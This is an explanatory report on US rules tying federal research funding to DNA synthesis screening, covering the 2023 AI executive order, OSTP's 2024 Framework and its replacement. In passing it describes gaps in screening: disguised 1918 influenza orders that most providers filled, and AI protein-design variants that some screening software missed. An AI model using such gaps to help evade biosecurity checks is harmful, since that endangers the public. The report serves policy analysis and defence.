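# The US rules tying federal research money to DNA synthesis screening: the 2024 Framework and its replacement

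## How synthetic DNA is bought and screened in the United States

Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA and RNA, and the people who place them, before the material ships. It is meant to keep the genetic material of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins away from anyone without a legitimate use for it. No US law makes companies screen all their orders. Since 2024 the federal government has tried to spread screening by telling recipients of its research grants to buy only from sellers that screen. The White House published the first such rule in April 2024, ordered a replacement in May 2025 and issued it on 5 November 2026. The new policy does not take full effect until October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear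 and biological threats.

### What companies sell and who buys it

A synthetic nucleic acid is DNA or RNA made to order from a written sequence rather than copied from an organism. The customer submits the sequence as a string of letters, one for each nucleotide, and a company called a provider builds and ships the molecule. The shortest products are oligonucleotides, usually single strands well under 200 nucleotides long, which laboratories use by the thousand in routine work such as diagnostic tests. Genes are double-stranded and can be several thousand nucleotides long. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer from a manufacturer and make its own DNA or RNA. No outside company then handles the individual orders, so any check has to happen when the machine is sold or inside the machine itself.

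The main buyers of synthetic DNA are pharmaceutical companies, universities, and contract research or manufacturing firms, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases, depending on which products one counts, and a higher share of purchases of oligonucleotides, which make up a growing part of the trade.

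Nearly all of this DNA is harmless, but some viruses can be built from their sequence alone. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available oligonucleotides, without using any live virus. Researchers had known for two decades that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could start an infection in cells. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the 2002 work shifted the policy debate because it removed the need for a sample. Someone who could not get a controlled pathogen from a laboratory might instead order its parts by mail.

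Experts disagree about how much this adds to the danger. Sceptics argue that buying oligonucleotides is only the first step of a long and difficult process, that much of the skill is hard to learn from written instructions, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Epstein and colleagues report that some sceptics regard screening requirements as largely for show, while experts at the other end of the debate expect AI assistance to erode the skill barrier and want screening everywhere. Because people who develop vaccines and diagnostics need sequences that resemble pathogens, sellers cannot refuse every such order and have to check the buyer as well.

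### How a company checks an order

Sequence screening compares an ordered sequence with known sequences to find any sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that the rules treat as a possible contributor to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended a method called "best match". Software searches GenBank, the public sequence database of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for the closest match to a stretch of the order. It flags the order if the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin and no harmless organism matches equally well. The second condition avoids flagging the many ordinary genes that dangerous organisms share with harmless ones. The software also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode, reading each of the two strands from three possible starting points, and compares those too.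 Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so a search of the DNA alone could miss a gene that had been altered without changing its protein.

Screening results depend heavily on the length of the stretch, or "window", that the software examines. A long window lets small fragments through, which a buyer could later join together. A short window produces more false alarms, each of which someone has to investigate, because short runs of letters are more likely to match something by coincidence.

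Customer screening means checking who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. For an ordinary order, the seller only confirms the buyer's identity and, if the buyer is foreign, checks lists of sanctioned people and organizations. HHS advises sellers to watch for warning signs such as an unclear identity, a stated use that does not fit the buyer's job, or odd payment and shipping arrangements.

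Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, a human expert reviews each flagged order and accepts it, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. HHS advises the company to ask how the customer intends to use the material and, if the answer does not resolve the concern, to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Companies find contacting the FBI awkward. A customer's sequences may be valuable trade secrets, and providers generally promise by contract not to share them with third parties, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

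Such screening can fail even at companies that practise it. In a 2024 test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised pieces of DNA from which a laboratory could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the test misleading because the orders came with the names of well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It argued that its members had therefore correctly screened a legitimate customer. That is a fair point about customer screening, but it leaves open how well the companies' software would have screened an order from an unknown customer. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft scientists showed that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. The team also helped write a patch,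 after which the software missed about 3 percent.

### Why screening stayed voluntary

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening and federal funding tied to the use of compliant sellers. The first rule to tie federal money to screening came almost two decades later. Six months before the recommendation, a reporter for *The Guardian* had used an invented company name to order a 78-nucleotide piece of the smallpox virus genome to a house in London. Federal agencies nonetheless settled on voluntary guidance, reasoning that it would be easier to update than a statute as the science changed and would need no new regulatory machinery. Companies were meanwhile writing their own screening rules and arguing about the cost. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed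 a fully automated check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper than paying experts to review matches, but critics called it less effective. The two firms dropped the proposal within months, and that November both helped to found the IGSC, whose protocol requires human review.

HHS published its own draft the same month. The draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), covered only double-stranded DNA of 200 nucleotides or more. In the final version of October 2010, HHS asked providers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but their software still only had to be able to catch stretches of 200 nucleotides or more. HHS left out oligonucleotides because it judged that building a pathogen from them was harder and that screening them would burden their makers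 more. Providers were to look for sequences unique to organisms and toxins already under federal control, either through export rules or as "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, found that most companies were following this advice. It said that a purchasing rule for federal grantees would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because grantees made up so much of the US market for double-stranded DNA.

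HHS broadened the Guidance in October 2023 but kept it voluntary. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), the recommendations now cover RNA as well as DNA and single strands as well as double, and the screening window is 50 nucleotides instead of 200. They also apply to manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, resellers, and customers. Customers are advised to tell the seller when an order contains a sequence of concern and to keep records if they pass the material on. The definition of a sequence of concern now includes any sequence that contributes to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's harmfulness, whether or not the source organism is under federal control. HHS asked companies to apply this wider definition "as soon as it is practical" and acknowledged that a database of such sequences might not yet exist.

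A company that took the advice had to pay for staff who understood molecular biology and software, or for a subscription to somebody else's screening tool, and for experts to examine flagged orders. Providers whom Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed for *Screening State of Play* disagreed over whether it was cheaper to do the work in-house or contract it out. The cost of gene synthesis fell by more than a factor of ten in the nearly two decades before *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* appeared in 2024, but *Safety by design* (2023) points out that the cost of screening did not fall with it. Commenters told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a markedly larger share of the total cost of making oligonucleotides, because following up on flagged orders took expensive expert staff.

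A rival that skipped the checks avoided those costs and could ship sooner. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, note that a company that screens risks losing customers who prefer quick delivery and few questions. Even small costs can matter in a business with thin margins. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy, but still names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which favours mandatory screening, calls the cost "modest" but argues that the market rewards firms that avoid it.

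HHS was less concerned, writing in ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the 2023 Guidance that the vast majority of companies already screened in a similar way, so its recommendations were unlikely to burden them. The two views are more compatible than they seem. Large providers did screen, partly because one disaster traced to mail-order DNA could ruin the whole industry. Smaller providers still screened inconsistently in 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and a buyer trying to avoid screening needs only one provider that doesn't screen.

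### Guidance, funding condition and regulation

The federal government can try to change this behaviour through guidance, a funding condition or regulation under a statute. The practical difference between these options is whom the government can punish under each.

HHS could not fine a provider for ignoring its 2010 or 2023 screening recommendations, and a researcher who bought from such a provider faced no penalty either. A provider could still break the select agent or export rules by supplying a controlled sequence to someone without authorization, whether or not it had screened the order.

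Regulation applies to anyone who carries out the regulated activity, whoever pays for the work. Congress passes a statute, and an agency writes binding rules under it. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, for example, people and institutions that hold select agents must register, and the HHS inspector general can impose civil fines on any person or organization that breaks the rules. Congress can also make an activity a crime. A 2004 law punishes the unauthorized synthesis of smallpox virus with 25 years to life in prison and fines of up to $2 million. Its definition of the virus is so loose that it arguably covers the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine, which shows why officials hesitated to legislate in a fast-moving field. Outside the select agent program, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research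 Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

A funding condition is a term that a recipient accepts in return for a federal grant or contract. It binds the recipient, usually a university or research institute, and the normal penalty for breaking it is the loss of present or future funding. Under the 2026 Policy, the recipient can also be liable under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government. The DNA provider has not agreed to the condition, so the government cannot fine it for failing to screen, but it could lose customers. That pressure can be considerable because many of its buyers may hold federal grants. A provider with only private customers can ignore it.

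The White House can create such a condition without a vote in Congress because Congress has already appropriated the research money, the agencies that distribute it set the terms of their awards, and the president can direct those agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that an executive policy without the force of law becomes mandatory in practice once an agency writes it into the terms of a grant. Biologists were used to this arrangement long before 2024. NIH makes compliance with its safety guidelines for recombinant and synthetic DNA work a condition of its grants, and those guidelines can apply across a whole institution, including to projects that NIH does not fund. Because the White House can create a condition this way without Congress, a later president can undo it just as easily.

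Two administrations used this power over DNA synthesis in four documents:

- **30 October 2023:** Executive Order 14110 on AI (the 2023 order), which called for a screening framework and a matching funding condition; revoked in January 2025.
- **29 April 2024:** OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) (the 2024 Framework), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; revised in September 2024.
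- **5 May 2025:** Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research" (the 2025 order), with 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 Framework.
- **5 November 2026:** NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2026 Policy), with duties that phase in until October 2027.

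## The 2023 AI executive order and its instruction on synthetic DNA

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered AI policy across the federal government, from safety tests for the most powerful models to visas for AI researchers. Section 4.4 dealt with the danger that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its second part, 4.4(b), contained the instruction on synthetic DNA and mentioned AI only once, in its opening clause. The instruction was the first federal screening requirement, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

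### Four tasks and their deadlines

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), assigned tasks to OSTP, NIST, the agencies that fund life-sciences research, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Two deadlines fell 180 days after the signing, and the other two fell 180 days after OSTP established its framework on 29 April 2024.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Write a framework that encourages providers to screen | 27 April 2024 |
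| NIST | Start work with industry on screening standards | 27 April 2024 |
| Research funders | Make recipients buy from sellers that follow the framework | 26 October 2024 |
| DHS | Develop a way to test screening systems, then report every year | 26 October 2024 for the testing framework |

Biden's order directed OSTP to create a framework that would encourage, but not require, providers of synthetic DNA to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. OSTP had to consult eight senior officials, including the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The framework had to set criteria for continually identifying sequences that could threaten national security. It also had to set standard methods for screening orders and verifying that the screening worked, including how providers should vet buyers of those sequences and report suspicious activity.

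NIST was to develop specifications for effective screening, good practice for managing and securing databases of sequences of concern, technical guides, and methods of "conformity assessment" (showing that a system meets a standard). Providers could choose whether to use them. NIST only had to "initiate an effort" by the deadline, so it could comply without finishing any of them.

The third task, the compulsory part, was for agencies that fund life-sciences research to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy from providers or manufacturers that adhered to the framework. This requirement also covered sellers of benchtop synthesizers, whom the instruction to OSTP had not mentioned. The agencies had some discretion because they were to act "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The national security adviser and OSTP were to review the agencies' terms for consistency.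 The order suggested an attestation from the seller as one way to show adherence.

An attestation is only the seller's word, and the order assigned DHS to check screening independently. DHS was to develop a framework for "structured evaluation and stress testing" of screening, including the systems providers used, and then report the results to the White House each year, with any recommendations for improvement. The order gave DHS no power to penalize a provider that did badly.

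### Why an order about AI covered DNA

The order explains this instruction in a single clause, which says that AI could "substantially" increase the risk that someone misuses synthetic nucleic acids. When OSTP released the framework, it called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies".

The argument is that AI may help someone design a harmful agent or work out how to build a known one, but a design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into a molecule, and a company that sells DNA can check the order at that point. The check works the same way whichever AI model the buyer used, and it does not depend on AI developers cooperating. The focus on DNA orders is older than the worry about AI. Mehta and Hopkins trace it to the 2006 report of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which recommended focusing on the point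 where a customer orders synthetic DNA and a company supplies it.

In 2023 the evidence that mail-order DNA was dangerous was stronger than the evidence that AI increased the danger. Officials could cite real events to show the danger of mail-order DNA: the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and a reporter's purchase of a smallpox fragment in 2006. On AI they had mainly warnings. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists several from the year before the order, including an October 2022 appeal to the White House by Representative Anna Eshoo, a July 2023 report by the organization Helena, and a Nuclear Threat Initiative report published in the same month as the order. The government itself worded the claim cautiously, describing the risks as "potentially made worse by AI", as quoted in the news outlet Science|Business's *US launches new controls*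 (2023).

Section 4.4(a) of the same order commissioned research on the risks of AI, so the White House knew it had not settled the question. DHS had 180 days to evaluate how far people could misuse AI to develop or produce weapons. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI might raise or lower biological risks. The National Academies committee began meeting only in June 2024, after OSTP had released its framework. At a CSET webinar that month, the panelist Steph Batalis defended this sequence, saying that some measures were ready to implement while other areas needed more research. That seems right for DNA screening. People could misuse mail-order DNA without AI, so the case for checking orders did not depend on what the studies found.

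The AI order brought an old proposal into federal policy, and the practical groundwork was already in place. HHS had published its revised Guidance on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the order. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, a 2024 paper for biosafety professionals, describes the order as helping to put that Guidance into practice. Members of Congress had also introduced two bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, but neither became law. At the webinar, Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, credited the new requirement to years of work by researchers, biosecurity experts and the companies themselves.

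Concern about AI had grown by 2026. In an October 2026 paper, Mehta and Hopkins write that generative AI now touches "nearly every step of the bioweapons development process", from the first idea and the design of a pathogen to testing, buying materials and dispersal. They think automated laboratories and AI agents add to the danger, and they still consider synthesis the main point for intercepting misuse. Both work at Johns Hopkins and argue for mandatory screening, so this is an assessment by advocates.

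Laboratory results on the design step are more mixed. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes work with Microsoft and the DNA provider Twist Bioscience in which researchers used AI tools to redesign harmless proteins that stood in for dangerous ones. The variants' predicted structures resembled the originals, but the variants did not necessarily still work. In a later, larger study, NIST and its partners measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven generative models and found that some kinds of model did clearly better than others. A disguised sequence that gets past the screening software may therefore produce a protein that doesn't work, but nobody can count on that as the models improve.

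More capable design tools make a check at the point of sale more useful, but they also make it easier to write a sequence that the check will miss, which weakens the AI argument for screening in one respect. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built on lists of known sequences may soon be obsolete. The order partly addressed this problem by calling for "ongoing identification" of dangerous sequences and for ways to verify performance, which were also the hardest parts to deliver.

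### What the agencies had produced by January 2025

OSTP released its framework on Monday 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline. The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the order's 180-day tasks on schedule. Six months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had also completed on schedule every task due in the first year, more than a hundred in all. What counted as completion differed considerably among the four tasks in section 4.4(b).

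The research funders' rule had not yet taken effect when the presidency changed hands in January 2025. In September 2024, OSTP had given federally funded researchers and institutions a grace period until April 2025, and about three months of it remained. The White House wrote in October 2024 that agencies would require funding recipients to buy from sellers that adhered to the Framework "starting in 2025", and NIH had told its grantees to expect this.

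NIST began early, announcing on 16 February 2024 a two-year agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit, to bring the industry together. EBRC held six online workshops between April and August and a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in September, with providers, makers of screening software, researchers and officials. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), published in the month the order was revoked, describes their progress.

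The most concrete products were a guide and a test. The guide, still a draft in January 2025, was a template that providers could use to document how they checked customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders, kept records and protected their data. The test was a set of sequences, each 200 nucleotides long, for testing a provider's screening, with an independent third party confirming the result. Providers previously had no way to measure how well their systems performed. NIST had built the set by January 2025 but had not yet released it to providers. According to NIST, six developers of screening tools tried the set, and it proved fit for purpose.

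The workshops made less progress on what the software should look for. Many sequences from regulated bacteria are harmless, while some from unregulated organisms are dangerous, so participants tried to define danger without relying on whether the source organism was regulated. They voted on which features of a sequence mattered most and ranked the type and scale of harm highest, but they did not turn this into a rule that software could apply. They also did not agree on a common database of sequences of concern, which would have made screening more consistent between companies. Somebody would have to decide what went into the database, pay for it and keep it current. It could also help the people it was meant to stop, and participants disagreed about how widely to share it.

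Verifying that providers screened their orders was a separate problem. An outside inspector could review a provider's records, but these contain customers' secrets, so both sides would first need detailed contracts. The alternative was to place test orders and see what arrived, which requires no access to confidential files but can give results that are hard to interpret. A company may flag an order, investigate it without contacting the buyer, and ship it, and the tester would see the same result as if the company had never screened it. EBRC concluded that no US agency had both the authority and the capability to verify providers' screening, so self-attestation was the appropriate method for the time being.

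Biden had asked DHS to organize something close to these test orders. The only public account of the department's work is one sentence in the White House summary of October 2024, which credits DHS with "an initial framework with principles" for evaluating screening in future and mentions no tests or results. DHS had to send annual reports to the White House but did not have to publish them, so an unpublished report may exist. But EBRC's conclusion three months later makes it unlikely that DHS was running a testing program. DHS's task was the only one of the four that would have shown whether sellers' attestations were true, and it had advanced the least.

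### The revocation

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled. His March letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the date. A Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security FAQ page wrongly dates the revocation to 25 January, and the law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* wrongly attributes it to Trump's May 2025 order on biological research.

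Cancelling an executive order ends the president's instruction to the agencies, so after 20 January section 4.4(b) no longer required DHS to report each year or the research funders to maintain a purchasing rule. Agencies could still do such work under their other powers, as NIST did when it began monthly tests of providers' screening in August 2025.

Revoking an executive order does not withdraw the frameworks, guidance documents or contract clauses that agencies have already issued because of it. Someone has to withdraw those separately, and how hard that is depends on their form. *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of work by the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes between executive orders, agency policy statements and agency rules. Rules are the hardest to remove, because the agency usually has to go through a new rulemaking. OSTP's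 framework was a policy document, so the White House could have withdrawn it quickly.

Trump's orders treated the earlier documents as still standing, since there would have been nothing to review if they had lapsed automatically. Order 14148 told two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set up a separate review of actions taken under the 2023 order and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. DNA screening was an odd target for that review because it placed no duties on AI developers.

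In the meantime, people outside government could not be sure what still applied. Mondaq's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*, a law-firm note, told government contractors that the full effect of the revocations would not be known until agencies began to act. EBRC wrote that it was unclear how the new OSTP would uphold the framework. The framework was still on the HHS website in May 2025, and whether a laboratory still had to follow its purchasing rule depended on the terms each funding agency had written into its grants.

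## The 2024 Framework: what sellers of DNA and synthesizers had to do

The government could enforce the 2024 Framework only against federally funded laboratories, but OSTP addressed most of the text to their suppliers. OSTP (2024) listed six things a provider or manufacturer should do: attest that it followed the Framework, screen orders, screen customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect data. A company that did all six could keep selling to federally funded life-science laboratories. OSTP took most of the detail from the HHS Guidance of October 2023, so a company had to read both documents.

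### Who had to comply, and how strictly

OSTP defined a provider as an organization that makes and distributes synthetic nucleic acids as a "transactional service", which left out scientists who make DNA for a collaborator. Besides the familiar DNA companies, the definition included contract research organizations, biofoundries (automated facilities that engineer biological systems at scale), cloud labs (which customers run remotely through software) and university core facilities that make DNA for their own researchers. A university could therefore be the customer for one order and the provider for another. A provider that sold through a reseller had to make sure the reseller followed the Framework too.

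OSTP phrased almost every duty as something a company "should" do, but it usually began the sentence with "To adhere to this screening framework", so a company that skipped the step could not honestly attest that it followed the Framework. A few items were optional. OSTP encouraged companies to report suspected export violations to the Commerce Department, recommended that they look closely at the security of their supply chains, and encouraged people outside federally funded research to use the Framework. Companies could choose commercial, open-source or home-made screening software, but OSTP expected them to judge it by NIST's standards once those existed. The head of a funding agency could grant exceptions, case by case, for health or national security reasons, after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

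### Screening the order

Before 13 October 2026, a provider had to check each 200-nucleotide window of an order for any sequence whose best match belonged to a federally regulated agent. A sequence that also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin did not count. The regulated agents were the select agents and, for international orders, the pathogens and toxins on the Commerce Control List, which names goods that need an export license. For the proteins that an order could encode, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) gives a matching window of 66 amino acids, because each amino acid takes three nucleotides to encode.

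HHS counted the closest sequence in the database as the "best match", "regardless of the statistical significance or percent identity". A stretch that only loosely resembled a gene of the anthrax bacterium was therefore a sequence of concern if nothing else in the database resembled it more. Companies didn't have to set a minimum similarity, but their results depended on which sequences their database contained. HHS also let companies use any other method they judged at least as good.

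### Screening the customer

For every order, a provider had to identify the customer by name, institution, address and contact details. It had to verify the customer's legitimacy only if the order contained a sequence of concern. This meant checking that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution, had a legitimate need for the material and raised no red flags. The institution had to legally exist and either work in the life sciences or have another relevant use for synthetic nucleic acids.

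The requirement that customers belong to an institution was stricter than HHS's advice. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations* (2023) includes an example of an amateur biologist with no affiliation who orders DNA to a home address. The provider asks questions, receives a research plan, several published articles and a newspaper clipping, and fills the order. OSTP's wording seems to exclude such a customer. The difference mattered little for purchases on federal grants, since nearly everyone who holds one works for an institution.

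Providers also had to include a field in their ordering systems where customers could declare that an order contained a sequence of concern, and give them a way to submit evidence of legitimacy with the order. Providers had to ask whether the customer would pass the material on to someone else and, if so, assess that person too.

### Reporting, records and data

Each company had to write down criteria for refusing an order. When it refused one, it had to report the order to the relevant authorities, including an FBI field office "where appropriate". This was somewhat firmer than the HHS guidance, which had only "strongly encouraged" companies to contact the FBI, but OSTP still let the company judge when a report was appropriate. OSTP also suggested that companies introduce themselves to their local FBI coordinator before they had anything to report.

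Companies had to keep their screening records for at least three years, even for orders they approved. These records included the flagged orders, the exchanges with customers, any further action, and the reasons for each decision about a flagged customer. HHS suggested a longer period, such as eight years, for companies that could manage it without undue burden. OSTP thought the records might help connect related orders placed with different companies, and said industry-wide cooperation on finding such orders could later become part of the standard.

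Companies had to protect two kinds of sensitive data. The first was customers' identities and designs, which are commercially valuable and had to be guarded like any trade secret. The second was databases of sequences of concern, which can be dangerous in themselves, especially when they include sequences from organisms that no list covers. OSTP asked companies that kept such databases to secure them in storage and in transmission, and to contact the FBI if they suspected a break-in.

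### How the duties of manufacturers differed

Until October 2026, OSTP asked synthesizer manufacturers to screen only their customers, not sequences. A DNA provider had to verify a customer's legitimacy only when an order was flagged, but a manufacturer had to verify it for every synthesizer it sold. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the buyer's institution would help keep the synthesizer from people without a legitimate use for it.

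In one of HHS's examples, a postdoctoral researcher orders a synthesizer for a virology laboratory and describes the research in advance. The manufacturer quickly concludes that the order is probably legitimate, but still asks for the university's policy on who may use such devices. It then helps set up secure accounts for the laboratory's staff.

Manufacturers had to have a way to track legitimate use of their synthesizers after the sale, including when a machine changed hands. Some synthesizers run only on chemicals that the manufacturer supplies. OSTP asked manufacturers to sell these chemicals only to customers whose legitimacy they had verified, even if the customer had bought the machine before the Framework existed. In an example from HHS, a drug company that has run a synthesizer since 2016 orders more supplies. The manufacturer never checked the company when it sold the machine,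 so it asks about the facility's screening policy before filling the order.

From October 2026, manufacturers also had to build in sequence screening that the machine must complete before it makes anything. HHS wanted this screening to be as good as a provider's and verifiable, so that someone could confirm that the machine checked every sequence against a current database and reported sequences of concern and tampering attempts in real time. HHS also warned manufacturers not to store a readable list of dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms on the machine, where a user might extract it.

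### The September 2024 revisions

OSTP revised the Framework five months after releasing it and listed four changes in an editor's note on its original announcement. The revision added the grace period for laboratories until April 2025, set out how companies should sign and update their attestations, and made clear that they should check the identity of every customer, not only those whose orders raised a flag. It also let providers fill orders for "exempted sequences" without verifying the customer's legitimacy. These sequences qualify as sequences of concern but pose "no known pathogenic or toxicity risk".

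The exemption dealt with a side effect of the best-match rule. Every living cell needs certain genes to copy its DNA or digest sugar, and the anthrax bacterium has its own versions of them. If an order matched the anthrax version exactly and no unregulated organism had an identical one, the software flagged it, even though the gene played no part in causing disease. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* reproduces OSTP's limits on the exemption. Providers could exempt only genes from bacteria, fungi and other non-viral agents, and only if nobody could reasonably think that the genes' function contributed to disease or toxicity. The examples are the genes for ribosomal RNA, which helps cells build proteins, and for two common enzymes, DNA gyrase and hexokinase. Providers could not exempt any sequence from a regulated virus, or any sequence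 that might restore the virulence of a weakened strain that the government had removed from the select agent list. Export rules still applied to exempted sequences.

OSTP called the new text on identity checks and exempted sequences a clarification. That is accurate for the identity checks, which HHS had previously recommended for all orders. The exemption looks more like a relaxation, since under the main text in April providers were to check the legitimacy of any order with a sequence of concern. HHS had already suggested in 2023 that providers might draw up a "pass list" of harmless genes from pathogens.

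### What was to change on 13 October 2026

OSTP included a second, stricter stage in the Framework from the start. It was to begin on 13 October 2026, exactly three years after HHS published its Guidance.

| | Before 13 October 2026 | Planned from that date |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 200 nucleotides or 66 amino acids | 50 nucleotides or 16 amino acids |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated agents | Also sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they come from |
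| Several short pieces ordered by one customer | HHS encourages providers to consider them together | Providers screen for whether the pieces could form a sequence of concern |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer screens the buyer | Machine also screens each sequence |

OSTP was firm about the shorter screening window and much less firm about the wider definition of dangerous sequences. Providers "should" screen each 50-nucleotide window, but they only had to "make efforts to implement a mechanism" for finding dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms. A company that tried and made little progress could still have claimed to comply.

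OSTP was to choose a group of officials from several agencies to work out what the wider definition meant. Before October 2026, the group had to assess the state of the science, recommend any changes to the Framework and give companies further guidance on the new definition. OSTP suggested that it consider the scientific evidence that a sequence contributes to disease or toxicity in humans and animals, how widely people know what the sequence does, and how easily somebody could misuse it. After the October 2026 deadline, the group was to propose updates about every two years, with the help of technical standards from NIST.

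The group could only make recommendations, and OSTP did not say what would happen if it produced nothing in time. HHS had told companies to define and document their own criteria for what counts as a sequence of concern. Without guidance from the group, each provider would have had to decide for itself which sequences counted. Well before the date arrived, the 2025 order called for replacing the whole Framework.

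### An order from a university laboratory

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a US university, working on a federal grant, orders a 1,500-nucleotide gene under the rules as they stood after September 2024. About 900 nucleotides are ordinary laboratory sequence, and the other 600 encode part of the envelope protein of Ebola virus, a select agent. HHS uses a similar order as the first case in its Companion Guide.

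The grant requires the researcher to choose a provider that has attested to following the Framework. The order form has a field for declaring whether the gene contains a sequence of concern. The researcher in this example leaves it blank, although answering yes and attaching proof of the project's approval would save time later.

The provider confirms the researcher's name, university, address and contact details, as it would for any order. Its software then checks all 1,301 overlapping 200-nucleotide windows in the 1,500-nucleotide gene, along with the proteins the gene could encode. The windows within the Ebola portion match Ebola virus more closely than anything else, and no unregulated organism has the same sequence, so the software flags the order. The provider cannot exempt the match, because it comes from a regulated virus. If the flagged part had instead been a ribosomal RNA gene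 from the anthrax bacterium, the provider could have exempted it and shipped the order after the identity check alone.

The provider now holds the order and asks the researcher what the gene is for and who will use it. HHS considers some evidence sufficient on its own, such as a document showing that the university has reviewed and approved the project, or proof from the university's responsible official that the laboratory is registered to work with select agents. The laboratory may not be registered, because the select agent program does not require registration for most work with genetic sequences alone. Weaker evidence, such as a publication record and a research plan, can count in combination. The provider also asks whether the material will go to anyone else. If a collaborator at another university will receive it, the provider has to assess the collaborator as well.

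Usually the researcher sends the approval from the university's biosafety committee, and the provider accepts it and ships the gene. The provider records the flag, the correspondence and its reasons, and keeps these records for at least three years. If the researcher does not reply, the order stays on hold.

The provider refuses the order if the answers to its questions add to its concern. It might learn that the university has no record of the person ordering, or that the person's job there would never involve buying DNA. HHS lists both as reasons to stop and call the FBI. The provider then reports the order and files a record of its decision. The agency funding the grant takes no part in any of these steps.

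### The dispute over what counts as a sequence of concern

Whether the provider's screening is useful in this example depends on the definition used to flag sequences. Experts have criticized the definition used before October 2026 for flagging too many harmless sequences and missing dangerous ones, and good evidence supports both criticisms.

The first complaint arises because most genes in a dangerous bacterium have no documented role in disease. Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’*, count fewer than two dozen that do among the roughly 5,700 protein-coding genes of the anthrax bacterium, or about 0.35 percent. A rule based on the source organism can flag any of the others. Viruses, by contrast, have few genes and use nearly all of them against the host. In SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, 24 of the 27 proteins directly exploit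 the infected cell. The source organism is therefore a fairly good guide to the danger of a viral gene.

False alarms add to the cost of screening and can also weaken security. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that reviewers who face a stream of harmless matches grow tired and may miss a dangerous one. *Safety by design* described a high rate of false alarms as a major problem with the screening tools of 2023.

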